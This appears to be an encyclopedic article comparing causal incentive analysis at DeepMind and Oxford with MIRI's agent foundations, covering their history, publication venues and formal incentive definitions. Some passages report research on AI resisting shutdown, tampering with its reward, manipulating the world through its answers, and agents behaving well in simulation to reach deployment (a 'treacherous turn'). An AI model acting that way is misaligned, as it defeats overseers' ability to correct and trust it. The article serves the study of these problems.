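# Causal incentive research at DeepMind compared with forum-published agent foundations

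## What are causal incentive analysis and agent foundations?

Causal incentive analysis and agent foundations are two bodies of theoretical research on agents, which are systems that pursue goals. Both serve AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Oxford and other universities have developed causal incentive analysis since 2019, publishing mostly at peer-reviewed conferences and in journals. They draw a graph of what causes what around an AI system to work out which parts of its surroundings the system would gain by influencing. Agent foundations is older and began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers study what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, and have published mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum,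 its sister site for alignment research.

### Agent foundations

MIRI released its agent foundations research agenda in December 2014 under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In July 2016, MIRI added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announcing that the paper would appear in a Springer anthology under a new title that included "Agent Foundations". MIRI changed the title to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning, that it was about to pursue in parallel.

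Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from three difficulties: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, stating beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their early mistakes. They give most of their space to the first, and illustrate their aim with the history of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess because, unlike in arithmetic, no move necessarily follows from the last. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the endings. Nobody can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical chess heuristic approximates, and so has a reason to trust the heuristic. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent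 of Shannon's tree for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda names six topics. Decision theory and the modelling of a world that contains the modeller are familiar from philosophy and economics. Logical uncertainty is about assigning probabilities to statements that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to compute. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The other two topics are value learning and corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers. They left out program verification, for example, although they considered it crucial, because an active community already studied it. Choosing topics this way steered the agenda away from subjects with established conferences and reviewers, which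 probably partly explains where the work later appeared.

The term has a second use, which goes back to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her own choice is one more fact about it. Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, which the paper calls "dualistic". It sorts the obstacles to a theory of agents like Emmy under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The list largely restates the 2014 agenda and adds subsystem alignment, which concerns the danger that parts of an agent come to pursue their own goals.

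According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, prioritized more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and has since replaced both with policy and communications. MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team, after considering keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Commenters on the newsletter described an attempt to find several former members a new home in a network named AFFINE, which raised only small sums.

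Work on agent foundations continued without MIRI, and some of it had never depended on the institute. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* is an Alignment Forum dialogue about how to strengthen and enlarge the field. *My research agenda in agent foundations* is the plan of one person, who hesitated to post it in case readers mistook it for a larger organisation's programme. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state formally, and prove, that AIXI, Hutter's idealised model of a dualistic agent, fails in ways others had commonly asserted. Wyeth works at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. So "agent foundations" now means theoretical research on agency for the sake of alignment, at MIRI or elsewhere.

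### Causal incentive analysis

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help people choose well. A person facing a choice marks the decision, the outcomes she cares about and the uncertain factors in between, then works out which option is best and which facts are worth learning first. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) "invert the perspective" in *Agent Incentives*. They assume that training will produce a system that chooses well according to its objective, and use the diagram to predict what that system will do.

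One of their examples is a recommender system that picks posts for a user and whose objective is clicks. The post affects the user's opinion, and post and opinion together affect the clicks. Write *D* for the post (the decision), *O* for the opinion and *U* for the clicks (the utility). The graph has three arrows:

*D* → *O*, *O* → *U*, *D* → *U*

Training will find the best post, but the engineer who draws this graph wants to know whether the recommender will get clicks by changing the middle variable. For instance, it might show polarising content that makes the user's clicks easier to predict.

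An arrow in the causal group's graphs means that one variable influences another, a notion of cause taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causality*, a forum introduction by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, says that one variable influences another if intervening to set the first would change the second. Setting the post changes the clicks, but setting the clicks, say by tampering with the counter, doesn't change the post the user has already seen. Statistics alone cannot settle the direction of influence, so the graph has to specify it. For example, a log in which political posts and agitated users go together is equally consistent with a recommender that agitates its users and one that shows political posts to people who were already agitated.

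A structural causal model (SCM) makes this exact. It has four parts, $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$:

- $V$ is the set of variables that the model describes, here *D*, *O* and *U*. These are the endogenous variables.
- $\mathcal{E}$ contains one exogenous variable for each of them, which stands for everything relevant that the model leaves out.
- $F$ contains one function for each variable in $V$. The function fixes the variable's value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and its own exogenous variable. The dependencies never run in a circle.
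- $P$ is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the chance in the model thus sits in the exogenous variables. Once they have values, everything else follows by calculation.

In an illustrative example, the recommender can show either a political or an apolitical post. A political post agitates the user with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves him calm, while an apolitical post always leaves him calm. An agitated user clicks on a political post with probability 0.9, and a calm user does so with probability 0.3. A calm user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.5. The political post therefore gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 clicks on average, compared with 0.5 for the apolitical post.

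**Interventions.** An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(*O* = calm), the user stays calm whatever he sees. The arrow from *D* to *O* no longer has an effect, but the arrows into *U* work as before, and the political post now yields only 0.3. A soft intervention instead replaces the function for *X* with a different function of the same inputs.

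The same method handles "what if" questions that mix two scenarios, such as how many clicks the political post would get if the user held the opinion he would have had after an apolitical one. Everitt and colleagues write these clicks as $U_{O_d}$, where *d* is the apolitical post, and call the construction a nested counterfactual. In the example, an apolitical post always leaves the user calm, so the answer is again 0.3. The drop from 0.66 to 0.3 is the part of the political post's success that comes from its effect on the user's opinion.

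A **causal influence diagram** (CID) is a causal graph without loops that has three types of node. Chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, represent ordinary features of the environment and have rounded edges. Decision nodes are squares or rectangles, and utility nodes are diamonds with no outgoing arrows. In the recommender graph, *D* is a square, *O* is a rounded node and *U* is a diamond.

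An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. This graph has none, so the recommender chooses without observing anything. If it could look up the user's earlier opinion first, an information link would run from a new node, *earlier opinion*, to *D*.

A CID contains no functions at all. For calculations, Everitt and colleagues add functions and exogenous variables for every node, but leave the decision node without a function. The agent supplies that one, and it is the agent's policy: a rule that maps what the agent observes, plus possibly a random draw, to what it does. With no observations a policy amounts to picking a post or tossing a coin between the two. With *earlier opinion* in view, it specifies a post for each opinion the user might hold. Once the policy is in place the model is an ordinary SCM, and one can compute the expected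 utility

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}],$$

the average, under policy π, of the sum of all utility nodes. An optimal policy is one that makes this number as large as possible. In the example it is to show the political post. The paper restricts itself to a single decision, which is less of a restriction than it sounds, because one "decision" can be the choice of a whole policy for a task with many steps.

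When a system includes an agent, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agent can adapt to it. Suppose the user's friends keep him calm. A recommender whose policy is already fixed goes on showing political posts and earns 0.3, while one that can adapt switches to apolitical posts and earns 0.5. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. Whether a system adapts in this way is a good clue to whether it is an agent.

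**d-separation.** Much of the appeal of a CID is that the bare graph supports firm conclusions before anyone has measured a probability, and the main tool for drawing them is d-separation. It determines when information about one variable can carry information about another, given that one already knows a set of variables *Z*. Information travels along paths, regardless of the direction of the arrows, and *Z* can block a path in these ways:

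| Pattern | In the recommender graph | When *Z* blocks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | *D* → *O* → *U* | *Z* contains the middle node, *O* |
| Fork | *O* ← *D* → *U* | *Z* contains the middle node, *D* |
| Collider | *D* → *U* ← *O* | *Z* contains neither the middle node, *U*, nor anything downstream of it |

A path is also blocked if one of its endpoints is in *Z*. Two variables are d-separated by *Z* when *Z* blocks every path between them. They are then statistically independent given *Z*, whatever the functions are. In the recommender graph, *O* does not d-separate the post from the clicks, because the direct arrow *D* → *U* remains open. If that arrow were deleted, *O* would d-separate them, and anyone who knew the user's opinion would learn nothing more about the clicks from knowing which post the user saw.

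The collider differs from the other structures because knowing its value opens a path between its causes. An attractive post or an agitated user could cause a click, so someone who knows that the user clicked and then learns that the post was dull has reason to suspect agitation.

The rule implies that an observation is worthless to an agent if it is d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. This holds for any numerical values in the model. However, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph alone cannot give the strength of an incentive. They also point out that the analyst must know the causal structure, though engineers often know it because they designed the agent and its objective.

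### Shared questions, and people in common

Both groups ask what an agent is, what a given agent wants, whether an observer can tell this from its behaviour, and whether it will let people switch it off. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues define an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction, and they want a theory that would recognise agents and measure agency. Soares and Fallenstein treat switching an agent off as the "shutdown problem", the problem of finding preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it. Everitt and colleagues approach the same problem through causal analysis, and say that a safe system should have an incentive to respond to the button.

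The two programmes frame these questions differently, as their treatment of Pearl's work shows. Soares and Fallenstein cite his causal reasoning as an example of an unsatisfactory method. In their example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma (each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does) against an exact copy of itself. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so an intervention on one move leaves the other unchanged, and the calculation favours betrayal, even though two identical programs cannot choose differently. This is an objection to an agent using Pearl's calculus to make its own decisions. The causal group mostly uses the calculus to analyse agents from the outside. Replying to a reader of the *Causality* post, the group described causality as mostly "a descriptive language" for talking precisely about AI systems. Pearl's calculus could do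 well as a descriptive language even if it fails as a method for making decisions.

Formal standards differ too. Everitt and colleagues give a definition and a proof for each incentive concept, while Demski and Garrabrant describe their own work as an informal survey. But Wyeth and Hutter prove theorems about embedded agents, so the difference in formality is not simply a difference between the two fields. Citations are a third point of comparison, but they are hard to interpret because the two literatures differ in subject as well as venue.

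The academic and forum communities also overlap. Ryan Carey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, as FHI reported. By mid-2023 it also had members at Imperial College, University College London, New York University and Barcelona, according to *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). Group members also post on the Alignment Forum, where they name agent foundations among the research directions they hope to complement. Readers there engage with the mathematics. One commenter on *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, asked whether the group's multi-agent models always have a subgame perfect equilibrium, a solution that rules out empty threats. The answer was that one always exists if each agent can coordinate its own decisions through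 a shared random draw, but may not exist otherwise. The group's publication list includes papers on decision theory and on variants of corrigibility, both topics from MIRI's agenda.

Agent foundations work has also appeared in academic venues. Springer eventually published the 2014 agenda, and Demski and Garrabrant cite a paper that MIRI researchers co-wrote for LORI 2015, a logic conference with Springer proceedings. Hutter has contributed to both literatures, working with Wyeth on embedded agents and with Everitt on a causal analysis of agents that tamper with their own reward.

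## How did the causal work reach AAAI, UAI and the journals?

Both founders of the Causal Incentives Working Group had worked on AI safety before they turned to causal models. According to the biography for a 2022 talk at University College London (Everitt, 2022), Everitt wrote the first doctoral thesis entirely on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Ryan Carey was an assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016 and 2017, published a conference paper on incorrigibility in 2018, and joined FHI that November, according to his CV. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about Pearl's causal models and how they might apply to problems in AI safety.

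The other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. DeepMind employed Everitt, who by August 2022 led a small team there on causal approaches to AGI safety. Carey interned there that summer. In "Agent Incentives", Everitt and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and Canada's natural sciences research council. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports AI safety research, funded Carey's doctoral studies.

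### Two preprints become one conference paper

The first paper came from DeepMind alone. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) ask which variables an agent would benefit from observing and which it would benefit from controlling. They call the first an observation incentive and the second an intervention incentive. In their running example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. It cannot observe how active the person is, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. It also receives an estimate of walking distance, but this adds nothing because the tracker computes it from the steps. Better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate and the advice more useful, so the system has an intervention incentive on the firmware.

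In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these definitions include incentives to influence or observe things that the agent cannot influence or observe. By the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot has an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Such incentives are of little help in predicting what the program or the pilot will do.

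Carey and colleagues therefore added two concepts that take the agent's abilities into account, and illustrated them with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her choice changes attendance, which changes the students' test results, so she has a control incentive on attendance. She has no control incentive on student illness, which also changes attendance, because she cannot influence it. A response incentive holds for a variable when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. The lecturer has a response incentive on the number of graduate students in the class, because she knows it and it bears on her choice. She has none on the reviews of her latest paper, which are irrelevant to the lecture, or on student illness, which she cannot know in advance.

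The paper published at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, merged the two preprints and kept all four concepts but renamed three. Observation incentives became "value of information" and intervention incentives became "value of control", terms decision analysts had used since 1966 and 1986 respectively. The newer control incentive became an "instrumental control incentive", which a variable has when the agent's decision can change the agent's expected utility through that variable. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues had defended "intervention incentive" against the older vocabulary, but they had also noted that an incentive to control something should imply an ability to influence it, whereas a person can value control he will never have. The AAAI terminology follows that distinction more strictly, and it also showed reviewers who knew the older literature where the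 concepts came from.

Everitt and colleagues published the merged paper in May 2021, in AAAI's technical track on Philosophy and Ethics of AI. They had subtitled the 2019 preprint "Part I" and promised a sequel on several decisions and several agents. No Part II appears on the group's publication list. Its planned subjects were covered instead in separate papers, some on games and one on the value of information across several decisions.

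### The papers and their venues

The table below follows the Causal Incentives Working Group's own list of its papers. It lists institutions only for authors who are group members or close collaborators.

| Year | Paper | Institutions | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives* | DeepMind | Preprint |
| 2019 | *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* | DeepMind | AI safety workshop at IJCAI |
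| 2020 | *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | Oxford, DeepMind, Toronto | SafeAI workshop at AAAI |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | DeepMind, Oxford, Toronto, Vector Institute | AAAI |
| 2021 | *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* | DeepMind, Toronto | AAAI |
| 2021 | *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford, DeepMind | AAMAS |
| 2021 | *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* | DeepMind, Australian National University | *Synthese* |
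| 2021 | *PyCID*, a software library | Oxford, DeepMind, Toronto | SciPy |
| 2022 | *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* | Oxford, DeepMind | AAAI |
| 2022 | *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* | Oxford, DeepMind | AAAI |
| 2022 | *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* | Oxford, DeepMind | AAAI |
| 2023 | *Human Control* | Oxford, DeepMind | UAI |
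| 2023 | *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial | Oxford, DeepMind | UAI |
| 2023 | *Discovering Agents* | DeepMind, Imperial College | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | Oxford, DeepMind | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford, Imperial College | TARK |
| 2023 | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | Imperial College, DeepMind | NeurIPS |
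| 2023 | *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* | Imperial College, DeepMind | Preprint |
| 2024 | *The Reasons that Agents Act* | Imperial College, DeepMind | AAMAS |
| 2024 | *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* | DeepMind | ICLR |

The group published five papers at AAAI in 2021 and 2022, but none of its later listed papers appeared there. From 2023 the work spread to more specialised venues, usually chosen to suit the subject. These included AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and TARK, which brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study rationality and knowledge. The list also includes one paper and one tutorial at UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, both from 2023. UAI is a traditional home for work on graphical models. "Discovering Agents", which gives a causal definition of an agent, appeared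 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and the long paper on agents that tamper with their own reward appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.

The paper on imperfect recall won a best paper award at TARK, and the one on causal world models received an honourable mention for ICLR's outstanding paper award. The group lists its paper on decision theories as a preprint, but UAI accepted "Human Control", the one on corrigibility, so overlap with MIRI's topics did not prevent publication.

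### From oracles to recommender systems

The 2019 preprint and the AAAI paper share much of their mathematics but apply it to different cases. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues worked through two applications, one of which was about fairness and used a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a larger share of men than of women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. The first does so to fill each department with the right number of students. The second secretly wants to shift the balance between the sexes and uses department choice as a stand-in for gender. Gender influences admission by the same causal path in both cases, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender. An observation incentive can therefore distinguish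 two policies that look the same when only the path from gender to admission is considered.

Their other application was a question-answering system, an idea from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). This is a powerful AI whose only goal is to answer correctly. Suppose investors who trust the system ask it whether a company will survive the week. If it predicts bankruptcy, they withdraw their money and the company fails, which makes the answer correct. In the graph, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from both to the reward. The system can therefore gain reward by changing the world, although people had proposed such systems partly because they seemed to have so little influence on it.

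Stuart Armstrong had suggested a remedy in 2017, which he called a counterfactual oracle. Its operators toss a biased coin after each question. If it lands heads, they read the answer, but the system's reward is zero whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and sets the reward. Everitt and colleagues show that heads removes the graph's arrows into the reward, so the system has nothing to gain from changing the world. Tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system still has an incentive to change the world but can't do so through its answer.

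In the AAAI version, Everitt and colleagues replace both examples. In the new fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The assumed graph has race affecting which school a student attends, and the school affecting the student's education, while gender does not affect grades. The graph therefore permits a response incentive on race but not on gender. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the incentive on race disappears too. The example connects the response incentive, the group's new concept, to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in a 2017 paper at the conference now called NeurIPS. Under their definition, a decision is unfair if changing a person's race or gender would change it. The second example replaces Bostrom's oracle with a product that millions of people already used, a recommender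 system that might polarise its users for clicks.

The discussion of advanced AI also shrank. The preprint has a subsection on the safety literature that covers agents tampering with their reward, their observations or a shutdown signal, and cites 2015 work on shutdown by Soares and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues observe there that such work often relied on philosophical arguments, or on a mathematical model built for one particular incentive, and they offer causal influence diagrams as a common language. The AAAI paper retains mainly a sentence on shutdown buttons and a paragraph on Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its objective or its overseer.

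The limitations section of the AAAI paper also leaves out three caveats that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019. They warned that their diagrams "effectively assume that agents follow causal decision theory", in which an agent weighs only what its choice would cause, and that other agents might need a different theory of incentives. They also acknowledged that they were assuming perfect rationality, and that incentives often depend on what an agent believes as much as on the facts. For a reader coming from agent foundations, the first caveat is probably the most important omission, because MIRI's objection to Pearl's calculus concerned exactly the agents that causal decision theory handles badly.

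Space must account for some of this, since the paper has nine pages in the proceedings and the preprint's main text runs to more than twenty. But a page limit doesn't determine which examples are kept, and those that were kept suited a conference where many readers cared about fairness and few had read Bostrom. The fairness material was already in the 2019 preprint, so it wasn't a late addition for reviewers. The preprint's abstract paired a hiring classifier that should ignore ethnicity with a learning agent that should not seize control of its own reward.

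Carey's thesis also gives an intellectual reason for keeping fairness and safety together. Fairness researchers had begun with purely statistical definitions, such as equal acceptance rates across groups, and had moved towards causal ones, based on whether race influenced the decision. Carey wanted a similar causal definition of how a controllable AI should behave, starting from the idea that an overseer's instructions should influence what it does. On this view, fairness research was a model for safety research as well as a subject that reviewers recognised.

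### A claim to an older literature

Both versions trace the work to decision analysis and causal inference. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, Ross Shachter introduced the value of control in 1986, and Pearl gave the arrows in the graphs a causal interpretation. Earlier authors had mostly used graphical tests to speed up the search for a good policy by discarding useless observations. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used the tests to identify what information would be useful to an agent, including information it cannot yet observe.

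The AAAI paper gave this earlier work more prominence. Its introduction takes the four concepts one at a time, noting who had defined each and what they had left unproved. For the value of information, Everitt and colleagues claim the first correct proof that the known graphical criterion is complete, meaning that it rules out every useless observation that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had attempted such a proof in 1999. Everitt and colleagues point out that the earlier criterion, taken literally, would classify the high school in the grade-prediction example as worthless, although it is the most useful information for the predictor.

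They also report that two other teams proved the completeness result independently in 2020, after the first preprint was online. Elias Bareinboim, a causal inference researcher, co-wrote both papers. This is good evidence that the group had found a problem that specialists in an existing field would have wanted solved whatever they thought of AI risk. A paper with such a result gets through peer review more easily than one whose authors must first persuade reviewers that the question is worth asking.

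### The same results on the Alignment Forum

In 2021 the group wrote a progress post about its first two years for DeepMind's safety research blog and copied it to the forum. The post opens with agents that might avoid correction, manipulate their users or interfere with their own training. It explains the four incentive concepts with a one-step Markov decision process (a standard model in which an agent sees a state, acts and receives a reward) instead of the grade-prediction example from AAAI. It also presents the second AAAI paper, on how learning algorithms react when people override their actions, partly in the forum's vocabulary. Some algorithms in the experiments behaved well in a simulation in order to reach deployment, and the group compared this behaviour to a "treacherous turn", the forum's term for an AI that cooperates until it no longer has to.

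The contrast is sharper in 2023, when the group presented overlapping material to two audiences. It gave a tutorial at UAI called "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI", then built on it in a sequence of forum posts called "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI". In the tutorial's abstract, James Fox and Tom Everitt refer to self-driving cars, stock trading and hiring. In the introduction to the forum sequence, Everitt and colleagues write that many people consider artificial agents "the primary existential threat from AGI-level technology". They say that an asteroid on course for Earth does not resist attempts to deflect it, whereas a misaligned agent might. They also ask when a language model might become an agent, when a group of agents becomes an agent in its own right, and whether artificial agents could deserve moral consideration.

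A later post in the sequence, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, illustrates the value of control with Mr Jones, who cares about how green his grass is. He would value control over the weather, and also a more accurate forecast. He has no use for control over the newspaper, because it can affect the grass only through information he can ignore. The same reasoning applied to the redundant walking-distance estimate in 2019. Unlike the AAAI paper, the post also interprets value of control as marking the limits of what an agent would influence if it could, which it treats as part of the agent's "cognitive boundary".

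The group also discussed its worries about AGI outside the forum. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) begin *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, on DeepMind's public website, by saying that they want to build safe, aligned AGI. The abstract of Everitt's talk at University College London also refers to AGI risks, and Carey's Oxford thesis discusses both the possibility that humanity loses control of its AI systems and the view of some experts that this is unrealistic or a distraction. These worries are most muted in the AAAI paper and the tutorial abstract, where the group had the least room and the most mixed audience.

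### The group since 2024

In April 2025, the group's publication list ended with the ICLR and AAMAS papers of 2024. *General agents contain world models* (June 2025) extends the ICLR paper's argument to agents that pursue many different goals and gives a procedure for extracting a model of the environment from such an agent's policy.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams, alongside those for interpretability, oversight and loss of control. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and "team" may be imprecise. In July 2023 Carey and colleagues showed thirteen members on a tutorial slide, of whom five were at Oxford and only two, Everitt and Jonathan Richens, were at Google DeepMind. The causal work is also not prominent among the fourteen recent Google DeepMind publications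 that the review lists. These deal mostly with interpretability, monitoring and the evaluation of current models, and none has causal models in its title.

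## When does an agent have an incentive to influence something?

In "Agent Incentives", Everitt and colleagues break this question into four: whether an agent would gain from knowing a variable, whether its best decision depends on that variable, whether it would gain from setting the variable directly, and whether it gains by influencing the variable through the decision actually available to it. The answers can differ for the same variable, as a more detailed version of the recommender example shows.

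Suppose the recommender chooses between an ordinary post (*D* = 0) and a polarising one (*D* = 1), and the user ends up either calm (*O* = 0) or agitated (*O* = 1). Of every ten users, two stay calm whatever they see, two are always agitated, and six become agitated only if they see the polarising post. Write *K* for the kind of user. The polarising post then leaves a user agitated with probability 0.8, and the ordinary post with probability 0.2. The utility is the probability of a click:

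$$U = 0.3 + 0.1(1-D) + 0.4\,O$$

Ordinary posts are slightly more attractive in themselves, but agitated users click much more. Averaged over users, the click rate is:

| Post shown | Opinion as it would be after an ordinary post | Opinion as it would be after a polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Polarising | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The graph has four arrows: *K* → *O*, *D* → *O*, *O* → *U* and *D* → *U*. The recommender can't show a post without also causing that post's effect on opinion, so it can only get 0.48 from the ordinary post or 0.62 from the polarising one, and it chooses the polarising one. The other two entries are nested counterfactuals.

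### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To test this, Everitt and colleagues add an information link from the variable to the decision, then compare the highest expected utility with and without the link. A recommender that could observe the kind of user, *K*, would show the polarising post only to the six users in ten whom it agitates. Its expected utility would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66 instead of 0.62, so observing *K* adds 0.04. The test doesn't work for variables downstream of the decision, because the new link would create a loop.

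This result depends on the numbers. If agitation had no effect on clicks, the graph could stay the same but knowing *K* would be worthless. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish a model that *has* an incentive from a graph that *admits* one, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it. The graph alone can rule out an incentive but can't prove that a particular model has one. A graphical criterion is sound if it never rules out an incentive that the graph admits, and complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph doesn't admit.

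The criterion for value of information adds a link from *X* to the decision, then applies the d-separation test for worthless observations. In the recommender graph, *K* would not be a worthless observation because the path *K* → *O* → *U* is open.

Soundness is easier to prove than completeness. If d-separation holds, the utilities have the same distribution for every value of *X* once the agent knows the rest, so it loses nothing by ignoring *X*. Completeness is harder because an open path only allows *X* and the utility to be statistically related, and even when they are, *X* may not affect the best decision. For example, if rain would spoil every possible outing equally, a forecast helps predict the day's enjoyment but doesn't help the agent choose where to go. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to construct, for any graph with an open path, a model in which *X* changes the best decision.

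The construction uses coins worth −1 or +1. A simple case has two fair coins, *S*₀ and *S*₁, and the utility is *D* × *S*₁, so the agent's decision *D* must match the second coin. The agent observes *W* = *S*₀ and *C* = *S*₀ × *S*₁, which shows only whether the coins agree. Neither observation alone carries any information about *S*₁, but together they determine it, because *W* × *C* = *S*₀² × *S*₁ = *S*₁. The agent gets a utility of 1 every time if it sees both, and 0 on average if it loses *W*. *C* is a collider, and observing it opens the path between its causes. Longer paths with more colliders need more coins, but the agent still multiplies its observations to recover the last coin.

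### Response incentives

A policy responds to *X* if some intervention on *X* would change the decision in some circumstances. Formally, there is a value *x* and a setting ε of the exogenous variables such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

An agent has a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to *X*. The original recommender has no access to *K* and shows everyone the same post, so it has no response incentive on *K*. If engineers give it access to *K*, it will have one.

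To apply the graphical criterion, one deletes every information link from an observation that fails the test for value of information, which gives what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction. The original graph admits a response incentive on *X* exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to the decision. To prove soundness, they show that some optimal policy uses only the remaining observations. If *X* has no directed path to those observations, it cannot affect that policy's decisions. To prove completeness, they reuse the coins and set *W* = *X* × *S*₀, with *X* normally equal to 1. Setting *X* to 0 removes the information in *W*, so under any policy the decision no longer tracks *S*₁ and must differ from the optimal decision in at least one setting.

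A variable can have either value of information or a response incentive without the other. In the grade-prediction example, a predictor that is given the student's high school has a response incentive on race but would gain nothing from learning race. Without the school, the predictor would use race if it could see it, but it has no response incentive because its predictions cannot respond to race. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

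### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, some soft intervention $g^X$ must raise the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

A recommender that could set opinions directly would agitate everyone and show ordinary posts, earning 0.8 instead of 0.62. If it could set the kind of user instead, it would make every user the kind who is always agitated and earn the same 0.8. Opinion and kind of user therefore both have a value of control of 0.18, even though the recommender cannot actually change the kind of user.

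The criterion is a directed path from *X* to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Without such a path, an agent could respond optimally to any change in *X* with a policy that ignores the deleted links, so the change would not affect the utility. The completeness proof has two cases. If the path avoids the decision, each variable on it can copy the one before, so switching *X* from 0 to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path passes through the decision, the proof reuses the coins, with *X* normally at 0. Setting *X* to 1 restores the information that the agent needs, so control can be valuable because it improves what the agent knows.

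### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence the variable. It compares the utility the agent actually gets with the utility it would get if *X* alone behaved as it would have under another decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π*, the expected difference between the two is not zero:

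$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0.$$

Here **pa**ᴰ is a particular combination of observations. The AAAI definition leaves the choice of *d* implicit, but Carey and colleagues explicitly required in their 2020 preprint that the difference be nonzero for some alternative decision.

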